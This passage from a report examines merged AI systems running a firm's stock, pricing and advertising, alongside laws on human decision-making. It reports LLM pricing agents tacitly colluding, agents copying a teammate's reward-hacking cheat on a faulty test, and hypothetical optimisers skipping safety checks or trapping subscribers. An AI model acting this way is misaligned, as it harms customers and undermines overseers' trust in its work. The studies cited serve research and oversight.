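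Later work mostly supports the pessimistic result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, finds that people and programs together are further behind the better of the two than previously estimated (g = −0.35). If programs keep improving, they will overtake people at more kinds of decision, and a person's approval will more often make the result worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds an exception for deliberately designed collaborations, such as those that give each side the part it does better. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like that.

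The people in these experiments had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same studies and found that the typical one lasted a single session, with about 30 decisions and no information about which had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included *outcome feedback*, in which people learn the correct answer after each decision. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study randomly assigned who received feedback, so the idea that feedback helps is promising but not established.

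A buyer can learn something from unsold stock. If she orders 200 jars instead of the program's 150 and 60 are left over, she knows the program's figure was closer. Pricing decisions are harder to check, because sales at £3.50 don't show how many jars would have sold at £3.80. People who override prices may therefore learn more slowly than people who override orders, even after years in the job.

For a merged system, the field experiments are better evidence than the laboratory ones, because they involved real merchants who had years of experience and knew things the program didn't. Even these merchants improved only some of the program's decisions. On performance alone, the case for having a person approve every decision looks weak, though the law may require it.

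### Losing the skill to step in

A firm might accept this and keep a few people on the loop for emergencies. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why that is harder than it sounds. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and automation removes the practice they need to take over well. The operator also needs more skill than she did for the ordinary work, because she steps in only when something unusual has gone wrong.

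Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also noticed that an automated plant can seem safe for years because its first operators learned their skills by running it by hand, which the next generation never did. A marmalade maker who leaves ordering to a program for ten years will probably still remember how quickly jars sell in December, but the manager she hires in the eleventh year won't have learned this.

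Amazon's experience suggests, in reply, that people need a different skill once the program does the work. People fixed the sock forecasts by finding out what was wrong with the data, not by being good at ordering socks, and auditors practise finding such faults every week. Most operational decisions in a shop are also less urgent than those in a control room. If the ordering program fails, the firm can usually repeat last week's order while somebody investigates.

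I find this reply, in its simple form, incomplete.

Herbrich looked for a fault because he already knew that white socks should be easy to forecast. An auditor who knew less about what sells might have accepted the gap.

The stronger reply is that a firm can give its buyers practice at little cost. Suppose buyers place a random 1% of orders without seeing the program's answer, and then see how both choices would have done. If the buyers' orders earn 5% less than the program's would have, the firm loses about 0.05% of its profit on all orders. If buyers placed 10,000 orders a day at a minute each, the work would occupy 21 people. They would get the regular feedback that most laboratory volunteers lacked, and the firm would again have human results to compare with the program's.

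Practice on ordinary orders doesn't prepare people for a port closure or a sudden shortage of sugar. Simulated emergencies can help, but as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Joining the functions makes it even harder for people to take over. A buyer who has kept in practice can set next week's order by hand, but the right order depends on the prices and advertisements the merged system was planning alongside it.

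## What goes wrong when joined optimisers run unattended?

A joined system can lose money or customers even when every program in it works as designed, so the staff responsible for stepping in may have no broken program to find.

### Orders that swing more at every step

Suppose the marmalade shop sells 150 jars a week and keeps three weeks' sales in stock or on the way. One week it sells 165. Its ordering program raises the target from 450 jars to 495, so it orders the 165 jars it sold and another 45, making 210. The factory's program receives only this order. If it also keeps three weeks' orders in stock, it raises its own target from 450 jars to 630 and makes 390. A 10% rise in sales has raised production by 160%. If the shop goes on selling 165 jars a week, its next order is for 165, and the factory makes only 30.

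This is the *bullwhip effect*, and the beer distribution game is the standard way to demonstrate it. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had four AI agents play the game as a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every agent chose how much to order from its supplier. Shipments typically took two weeks, and only the retailer saw what customers bought. The aim was to keep down the whole chain's cost of holding stock and filling orders late.

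The researchers compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played under the same conditions. Without special preparation, agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, had costs 77% below the students'. The best set-up, which added a spending cap, shared data and better instructions, cut costs by as much as 80%. Students are easy to beat, although earlier experiments found that working managers do about as well as students in this game.

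Those are averages. Long and colleagues ran each version 30 times with the same customers and the same instructions, and the costs still differed a great deal:

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Typical spread, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
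| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

In any given week, the retailer's orders hardly changed from run to run, while the factory's changed a lot. The differences also grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this *agent bullwhip*. It starts with the agents' own inconsistency, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect starts with a change in what customers buy. When the researchers had customers buy exactly four units every week, the orders higher up the chain still varied widely.

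Under the marmalade rule, a small inconsistency grows. If the shop's agent orders 150 jars in one run and 170 in another after identical sales, the factory makes 150 in the first run and 230 in the second. The difference grows from 20 jars to 80, and would reach 320 with one more company above the factory.

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100, and the swings remained. The agents tended to overreact to a backlog or forget the goods already on the way, so asking a hundred times mostly repeated the mistake. Any difference left after the vote then grows at each company, as before.

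Training worked much better. The researchers ran batches of simulated games and made the model more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs than in the other games in the batch. One model learned from all four positions, and a copy of it then ran each company. The average cost fell by 40% and the worst result by half. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

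Long and colleagues conclude that agents pursuing local objectives do not learn to coordinate. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, though it may be true, because in the version they report, the successful training also scored each agent on its own costs. The benefit may have come mostly from letting one model learn what the other three positions are like.

The spending cap needed no training. It limited the agents' spending to twice total customer demand, which stopped an agent that had run out of stock from placing an enormous order. It cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper gives a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another, but the 45% fall in its worst result is more useful to a firm worried about disasters. The researchers knew total demand before they set the cap. A real firm has to guess it, and a cap that is too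 tight will block the larger orders needed to meet a genuine surge in demand.

A merged system has more loops of this kind than a supply chain does. If the shop is overstocked, the pricing program cuts the price and sales jump. If the ordering program treats that jump as growing demand, it buys more, and the shop is soon overstocked again. Joining the programs more thoroughly, so that the sales forecast accounts for the planned price, fixes this. Smaller steps also help, as they did when the hamper firm's internal price began to swing.

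A manager who saw the factory about to make 390 jars one week and 30 the next would probably ask why. But people also produce the bullwhip effect, and the students' costs were higher than the agents'. Four managers who each approved one company's orders could easily make matters worse. One person who could see the whole chain would have a better chance of catching the problem, though a cap would prevent much of it at no cost. Nobody watching a single live system can see the run-to-run differences. To find them, a firm has to test its agents on the same situation many times before it lets them order anything. The models in the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may be steadier, but a firm can't tell from average cost alone.

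### A target that leaves something out

Suppose a merged system runs the marmalade business steadily, and its objective is this quarter's profit. It switches to a cheaper fruit, which raises the profit on each jar from £1.50 to £1.70. Customers notice slowly, and each week the shop sells two fewer jars than the week before.

| | Good fruit | Cheap fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the first quarter | £2,925 | £3,050 |
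| Profit in the second quarter | £2,925 | £2,475 |

The system picks the cheap fruit because it counts only the first quarter. Suppose that going back to good fruit would stop the decline in sales but not win back lost customers. At the start of the second quarter, the forecast is £2,418 for going back and £2,475 for keeping the cheap fruit, so the system keeps it. Good fruit doesn't have the higher forecast until the third quarter, by which time the shop has lost a third of its sales.

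A pricing program with the same objective could not have done this, because it doesn't buy the fruit. Joining the functions gives the optimiser more ways to increase its objective. It could also raise this quarter's profit by paying the sugar supplier late or skipping a check for broken glass. Some harmful plans need several functions at once. For instance, a merged system could sell a cheap first box to customers who tend to forget to cancel, then charge them a high price for later boxes. This requires control of both advertising, to choose who sees the offer, and pricing, to set the renewal price.

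With separate departments, a production manager who cares about the recipe would also complain about the fruit, and the owner would hear of it. A merged system makes the trade-off inside a calculation. But merging also removes the narrow departmental targets that made the hamper firm lose money on deliveries. The firm gains from this if the system's objective is good, but a bad objective does more damage than the departments could have done separately.

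Google had a problem of this sort with its search advertisements. Showing more of them raises revenue immediately, but people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them all. In 2015 the Google researchers Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described how they measured this effect. They showed randomly chosen groups of users different advertising for a time, then showed every group the same advertising and attributed any remaining difference in how often people clicked to what they had learned. As a result, Google halved the amount of advertising on its mobile search pages and gave more weight to quality in its auction.

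An ordinary short experiment would have missed the effect, and so would any optimiser that relied on one. A person approving advertisements one by one would also have missed it, because each advertisement did bring in money. Somebody found it by doubting the measure and testing it. That is a job for whoever sets the objective, and it takes a few people several months rather than a reviewer for every decision.

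Other gaps in an objective are obvious to anyone who is watching. In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people hurried to leave the area. Uber's software, which had no information about the siege, registered a surge in demand and raised fares, with a minimum of 100 Australian dollars. Uber at first defended the increase as a way to attract drivers, then offered free rides and refunds. A person supervising the software with the news on would have stopped the increase within minutes.

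An owner can protect some things with guardrails, such as a fixed date for paying suppliers or a safety check that the system can't remove to save money. To catch harms that nobody has foreseen, the firm needs to look regularly at outcomes the system isn't optimising, such as complaints, returned goods and what suppliers say about the firm. Once the system starts to optimise the number of complaints, that number becomes much less useful as a check, because the system can also lower it by making it harder to complain.

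### High prices without an agreement

Two marmalade shops stand on the same street, and each can charge £3.50 or £3. Each makes £225 a week if both charge £3.50, and £150 if both charge £3. If only one charges £3, it makes £300 and the other makes £75.

In any single week a shop earns more by charging £3, whatever the other charges, so competition should bring both prices down. But suppose each shop responds to a cut by charging £3 for the next two weeks, after which both return to £3.50. A shop that cuts its price would gain £75 in the first week and lose £75 in each of the next two. So neither shop cuts, and customers pay the higher price even though the owners have never spoken to each other. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

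Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can arrive at the same arrangement by trial and error. They used *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each of two programs could charge 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices. It kept a table with an estimate of how profitable each price would be after each pair of last prices, 3,375 entries in all. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one. After each period it corrected one entry. With typical settings the correction was:

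new estimate = 85% of the old estimate + 15% of (profit now + 95% of the best estimate for the next situation)

The last part of the formula makes collusion possible. If a price cut tends to lead to a period of low prices, the situation that follows the cut gets a low estimate, which lowers the estimate for cutting the price.

The pricing programs tested by Calvano and colleagues earned profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could communicate only through their prices. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then prices gradually recovered. Calvano and colleagues also tested programs with no memory of past prices and programs that gave little weight to future profit. Neither kind can gain from a threat of punishment, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level.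 This is good evidence that prices in the main experiment stayed high because of the threat, and not because the programs had failed to find a better price.

The main objection is that the programs take too long to learn. With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle. A shop that changes its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changes it every minute would need about 19 months. However, prices began to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its rivals' programs behave.

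The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a study published in 2024, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted it. An early version of the study put the rise at about 28% and found that it appeared roughly a year after adoption, as one would expect if the programs were slowly learning not to undercut each other. But the economists could not see the software, so what it had learned is also an inference.

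Language models need no such training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of pricing agents in plain language to maximise long-run profit, and said nothing about cooperating or avoiding price wars. Within 300 periods the agents were consistently charging more than the competitive price. Instructions that repeated the emphasis on long-run profit brought profits close to a monopolist's, while slightly different wording, which mentioned selling more by charging less, led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level.

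The researchers also tested whether fear of a price war was a cause. They paused a simulation partway, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, so better models have not solved the problem.

These experiments mostly pit an agent against a copy of itself, and real competitors differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the competitors, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent here is one whose instructions stress long-run profit, and a "short-sighted" one looks only at the present:

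| Competitors | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient and a short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened the collusion, and with five sellers it almost disappeared. A difference in model size didn't weaken it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. Tacit collusion is therefore much more likely in a town with two petrol stations that buy the same software than in an online marketplace with fifty sellers.

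How a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, a market in which most ordinary learning programs end up near the competitive price. Agents that set one price each period after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that read only a summary every 25 periods, and chose a range of prices to draw from, competed prices down. Both designs are sensible, and the second is cheaper to run. An inspector could not tell from the agents' instructions alone whether prices would stay high.

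The marmalade firm can protect its customers' trust by having its system plan further ahead than a quarter, but Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that this may also make the system more likely to keep prices high, because patience sustains collusion. None of these experiments gave the agents control of stock or advertising, and joining those functions to pricing might strengthen or weaken the effect. For example, a merged system could build up enough stock to serve a rival's customers, which would make the firm's threat to cut prices more serious.

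Telling the agents not to collude seems to do little. In *Institutional AI* by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), pairs of agents chose how much of several products to sell, and often divided the products between themselves. A written ban produced no reliable improvement. When a separate program watched the market and imposed penalties under published rules, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A single firm can't penalise its rivals as researchers can in a simulation, but it can keep their prices out of its agent's data or have the agent compete in simulations before release.

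A human reviewer would probably miss this failure, because prices are steady, profits are good and no single price looks absurd. To notice it, somebody would have to ask why margins had risen when costs and demand had not, and the people best placed to ask have little reason to question good profits.

### Errors that pass from one part to the next

Suppose a scanner at a marmalade maker's warehouse records a delivery of 1,200 jars as 12,000. The pricing program cuts the price to clear the stock, the marketing program doubles the advertising and the production program cancels next week's batch. Each decision would be reasonable if the figure were correct, but the programs have no means of checking it, and by the evening the firm is selling jars it doesn't have.

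The mistake also becomes harder to see as it spreads. A manager who questions the low price finds that it agrees with the stock figure, the advertising plan and the production schedule. All three come from the same scan, so their agreement doesn't confirm the price. Someone approving the price on a screen would probably miss the error, though a visit to the warehouse would reveal it at once.

Amazon had a similar problem in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that four serious incidents hit its shopping site in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. During an outage on 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

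Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI. In its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also says that AI-written code caused none of the outages. But Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that a briefing note first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon's account of the wiki error is more detailed, and it is enough to show the mechanism even if AI played a larger part in other incidents.

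A person was in the loop, because the engineer could have rejected the advice. A second engineer who knew the system might have caught the error. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of a Business Insider report, says a rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed in some of the failures.

Amazon reportedly responded by adding more human review. NDTV describes a 90-day programme covering 335 important systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. Both statements can be true if the rules apply to everybody who changes an important system. Two reviews are practical for software changes because there are far fewer of them than there are prices and orders for a retailer to decide each day.

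The outages are only indirect evidence about merged systems, because they were caused by software changes rather than by an optimiser's decisions about stock or prices. But they show how far one piece of bad information can spread when each step is designed as if the previous one had checked it.

AI agents can pass on bad conduct as well as bad data. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, as did about a third of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming, so the figures can't be applied directly to buying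 or pricing. But a firm whose agents read one another's past work should remove bad examples from the shared record, because marking them as rejected may not be enough.

The most useful protection against wrong data is a check that doesn't depend on the same source. The marmalade firm could compare each delivery with the supplier's invoice and hold back any stock figure that differs by more than a few jars. It could also limit how far a price may move in a day, and try large changes in one shop before the others. With those limits, the false 12,000 jars would lead the firm to sell at a slightly low price for one afternoon, though somebody would still have to find the faulty scanner.

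## Does the law require a person to decide?

The firm with the faulty scanner would not have broken the law by letting its programs cut the price without asking anyone. Neither the EU nor the US has a general rule requiring a person to approve decisions about stock, production, ordinary pricing or advertising. The law is stricter about decisions that affect workers, and a merged system may start making such decisions as a side effect of planning deliveries.

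### Stock, production, prices and advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm, and places heavy duties on *high-risk* systems. Ordering jars and bidding for advertisements are not on the high-risk list. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes systems with little or no risk as unregulated.

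Manufacturing algorithms are more likely to fall under the high-risk rules, because AI that protects people's safety in certain products can be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that a program meant only to optimise performance has no safety function. A program that schedules the marmalade kettles is therefore outside the high-risk rules, but one meant to stop a kettle from scalding somebody has a safety function. The amendment leaves most of the detail for machines to separate machinery rules, with new AI requirements due by August 2028.

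The law requires a person's approval in some industries. In the EU, a medicine manufacturer can't release a batch until a "qualified person" has certified it. A marmalade maker has to follow food safety law, but nobody has to sign for each batch.

American law mostly regulates what a firm does and lets the firm choose who or what makes the decisions. For example, the firm whose merged system sells a cheap first box online to people who tend to forget to cancel must, under federal law, disclose the subscription's terms clearly, get the customer's consent and offer a simple way to cancel. A manager's approval would not excuse an offer that broke those rules.

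### When software makes a contract

If a program orders 12,000 jars by mistake, the firm usually has to pay for them. Under American federal law, a contract made by software is as valid as any other if the software's action is legally attributable to the firm. Almost every state has also adopted a model law under which two programs can make a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. EU law requires member countries to allow electronic contracts, but national law settles most questions about who is bound.

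Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds on fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer the difference in fare.

Obvious mistakes are harder for the law to deal with when programs make the contracts. In 2017 a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led traders' accounts to buy a currency at about 250 times its market price. The seller was also trading through a program. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that nobody could have believed the price was genuine. Singapore's highest court ruled against the exchange in 2020. Because programs had made the trades, the majority considered what the seller's programmer had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. Under that approach, a firm that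 writes its buying program to look for rivals' pricing errors would be in a weaker position than one whose program happens to benefit from an error.

A firm also can't escape liability for a dangerous product by showing that software made the decision. If a merged system skips the check for broken glass and a customer is hurt, EU law already makes the producer liable without proof of carelessness. New EU rules, which member countries must adopt by 9 December 2026, extend this liability to software, so the injured customer may also have a claim against the system's developer. The new rules don't cover a firm's own lost profit, so a firm whose system buys too much sugar has to rely on its contract with the developer.

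### Decisions about workers

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Setting the price of a jar isn't normally such a decision, because the price is the same for everyone, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. When an agent hired two baristas for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, it was therefore doing something the law regulates much more strictly than ordering 120 eggs.

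In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million under this article. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if low ratings persisted. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the system. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

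The AI Act will add a second set of requirements. Its high-risk list includes systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a person's work, evaluate workers, or allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. A firm that uses one must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let them understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They don't have to approve each decision, so for most high-risk systems a person on the loop is enough.

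These duties are not yet in force. They were meant to take effect in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for worker management and the other listed uses. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the delay was partly due to late technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

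The duties do not apply to a system already in use before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Firms therefore have a reason to install worker-management software before that date and leave its design unchanged afterwards. Connecting an old scheduling program to pricing and logistics might well count as a significant change.

The strictest rule covers work through apps. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, allows a delivery or ride-hailing platform to assign jobs, set pay and fix working hours automatically. But a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The platform must also:

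- explain automated decisions and have a contact person to discuss them
- answer most workers' requests for a review within two weeks
- study the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years
- employ enough people with the authority to override them, and protect those people from dismissal for doing so.

A platform like Meituan could keep assigning orders every 30 seconds under these rules, but its software could not block a courier on its own.

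Member countries had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before it, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country adopts it, so a courier in Berlin can't yet rely on the human-decision rule against a platform. The GDPR already applies in every member country.

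The US has no general federal law that requires a person to approve work shifts or dismissals, but anti-discrimination laws apply whether a person or software decides. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many larger businesses to tell people when software replaces, or nearly replaces, human judgement in decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal. In some cases, people will be able to opt out or appeal to a person.

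### How a merged system reaches workers

Suppose the marmalade maker opens a depot in Dublin with six drivers. Its pricing program used to set the price of hampers, and a supervisor wrote the rota. Now that one system does both, it predicts a busy Saturday, so it lowers the price, calls in two more drivers and gives the best-paid routes to the drivers who have been fastest. The same calculation now sets a price, which the law doesn't require a person to decide, and the drivers' hours and pay.

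| What the system decides | Main EU rule | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Price, stock and advertising budget | No general approval rule | No |
| The next parcel goes to the nearest free van | Probably outside the high-risk list | Usually no |
| The best routes go to the fastest drivers | AI Act, from December 2027 | No, but trained people must be able to override it |
| A slow driver loses her job | GDPR, already in force | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
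| A delivery app blocks a courier's account | Platform Work Directive, where national law has adopted it | Yes |

The second row is less certain than it looks, because in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's automated matching of drivers with passengers affected drivers enough to fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. If drivers are paid by the job, even a program that only finds the nearest van may determine what they earn. The Platform Work Directive probably wouldn't apply to the Dublin depot, because the firm sells hampers and organising drivers is only a small part of its business.

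The firm can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a supervisor approve the rota. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification and matters only as evidence that the software does a narrow or preparatory task.

A better option is to keep the rota out of the merged system. The system could ask for 14 hours of driving on Saturday, and a supervisor could decide who does them. Keeping the rota out is easy when internal prices link separate programs, because the pricing program needs no data on individual drivers. If one large network makes every decision, the firm will find it much harder to show which part manages people. The supervisor's rota may not be the cheapest, so the firm would lose a little profit, but it could leave prices and stock entirely to software.

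### Shared pricing software and personal prices

New American rules on pricing algorithms concern whose data the algorithms use and what customers know. In the best-known case, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, in 2024. The department alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, which the company used to recommend rents to competing landlords.

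Under the settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage's software may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and it may not use them to estimate price effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts or aligned competing landlords' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement binds only RealPage, which admitted no wrongdoing.

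The settlement doesn't require a person to approve each rent. The government sued even though landlords' staff could already reject the software's recommendations. Having a person approve each recommendation doesn't make it lawful for competitors to pool confidential information.

Using the same software as a competitor isn't illegal in itself. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing program. The customers suing the hotels no longer claimed that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data.

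California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data, even public data. It forbids using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing another firm into adopting the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits harder to dismiss at the first stage, because the plaintiff need not present facts that tend to rule out independent action. A marmalade maker that runs its own program on its own sales is unaffected. A maker that rents the same program as a competitor has reason to check what data the supplier combines and whether the maker is free to ignore the recommendations.

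New York has required disclosure since November 2025. With some exceptions, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set that customer's price by algorithm must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation can cost up to $1,000. Random price experiments like those on Instacart would probably need no notice if they ignored personal data. The EU has required online sellers to disclose automated personalised prices since 2022.

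None of these laws directly addresses programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement or shared data, as they have in experiments. Under American and European competition law, parallel high prices generally count as a cartel only if there was some agreement or contact between the firms. The European Commission's guidelines hold a firm responsible for its pricing algorithm much as for an employee, but that helps only when the conduct would also be illegal for an employee. This leaves considerable scope for a merged system to keep prices high legally, and requiring a person to approve them would not change that.

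### Directors and the duty to monitor

A firm can't put its merged system on the board. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and Germany requires company managers to be human.

Directors don't have to make operational decisions themselves. In Delaware they can manage the business or direct others who do, and they have long left prices and orders to employees. Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, courts have expected directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and to respond to warnings. In 2023 a Delaware court confirmed that senior officers have a similar duty within their own areas.

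In 2015, a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Shareholders alleged that managers had received warnings, but that the board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let their claim go ahead in 2019. By the same reasoning, directors of a company that uses a merged system should probably arrange to hear about contaminated batches, illegal prices and injured drivers, even if they never review an order for jars.

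The standard is hard for shareholders to meet because they have to show that directors acted in bad faith, such as by having no monitoring system at all or knowingly ignoring warnings. Directors would very probably not be liable if their optimiser only lost money by charging the wrong price, because courts distinguish taking a bad business risk from failing to prevent lawbreaking.

### Could an algorithm run a company?

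Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law already lets software, in effect, control a company. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, largely set its internal rules. A person sets up an LLC with an agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, gives it some money, and then resigns as its only member. If the agreement lets the company continue with no members, the program then controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue.

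Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, took the argument further in 2018 and worried mainly about criminals. An algorithm can't go to prison, and a chain of anonymous companies could hide where it runs. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) quotes LoPucki's view that competition between states for company registrations makes it "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities". If one state banned such companies, they could move to another.

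The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that the trick probably fails at its last step. Many LLC laws dissolve a company after 90 days without members, and Scherer argued that lawmakers allowed the 90 days so that somebody could find a new member or wind up the business. Bayern thinks some of these laws let the founders write their own rule instead. He has also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member. A court might refuse to recognise either arrangement, but a company could do business for years before anyone challenged it in court.

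Davis accepts much of LoPucki's description but thinks governments could require companies to reveal their owners and directors, and allow only humans to own them. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners to the government. Banks usually still ask who controls a business before opening an account, which may be a bigger practical obstacle for an ownerless company than anything in company law.

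An established firm wouldn't need Bayern's method to let software make nearly every decision. It could keep the human directors the law requires, and they could adopt whatever plan the merged system produced and read a quarterly report on safety and legal compliance.

### A responsible person and a person who decides

The rules on directors make sure that courts and regulators can find somebody to hold responsible, but not that this person has thought about any particular decision. Article 22 of the GDPR and the human-decision rule in the Platform Work Directive are more demanding, because they are meant to ensure that a person actually makes up their mind about a worker's case.

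Courts have started to check whether a person really made the decision. In the 2023 case in Amsterdam, Uber argued that its staff had reviewed some of the decisions to remove drivers for suspected fraud, but the judges found that the review was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. By that reasoning, a risk score could count as an automated decision to remove a driver if a manager nearly always follows it.

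The statutes leave judges to decide much of what counts as human involvement. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) argues that neither law deals adequately with the quality of human oversight. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a policy may describe a person as in the loop while the workflow gives them little time, information or authority. California's new privacy rules are more specific, counting a person as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

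Time is the easiest of these to measure. An employee who approves 1,000 suspensions in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each driver, which is too little to decide much, whatever the employee's training and authority. A regulator could compare the time spent on each case with the length of the file.

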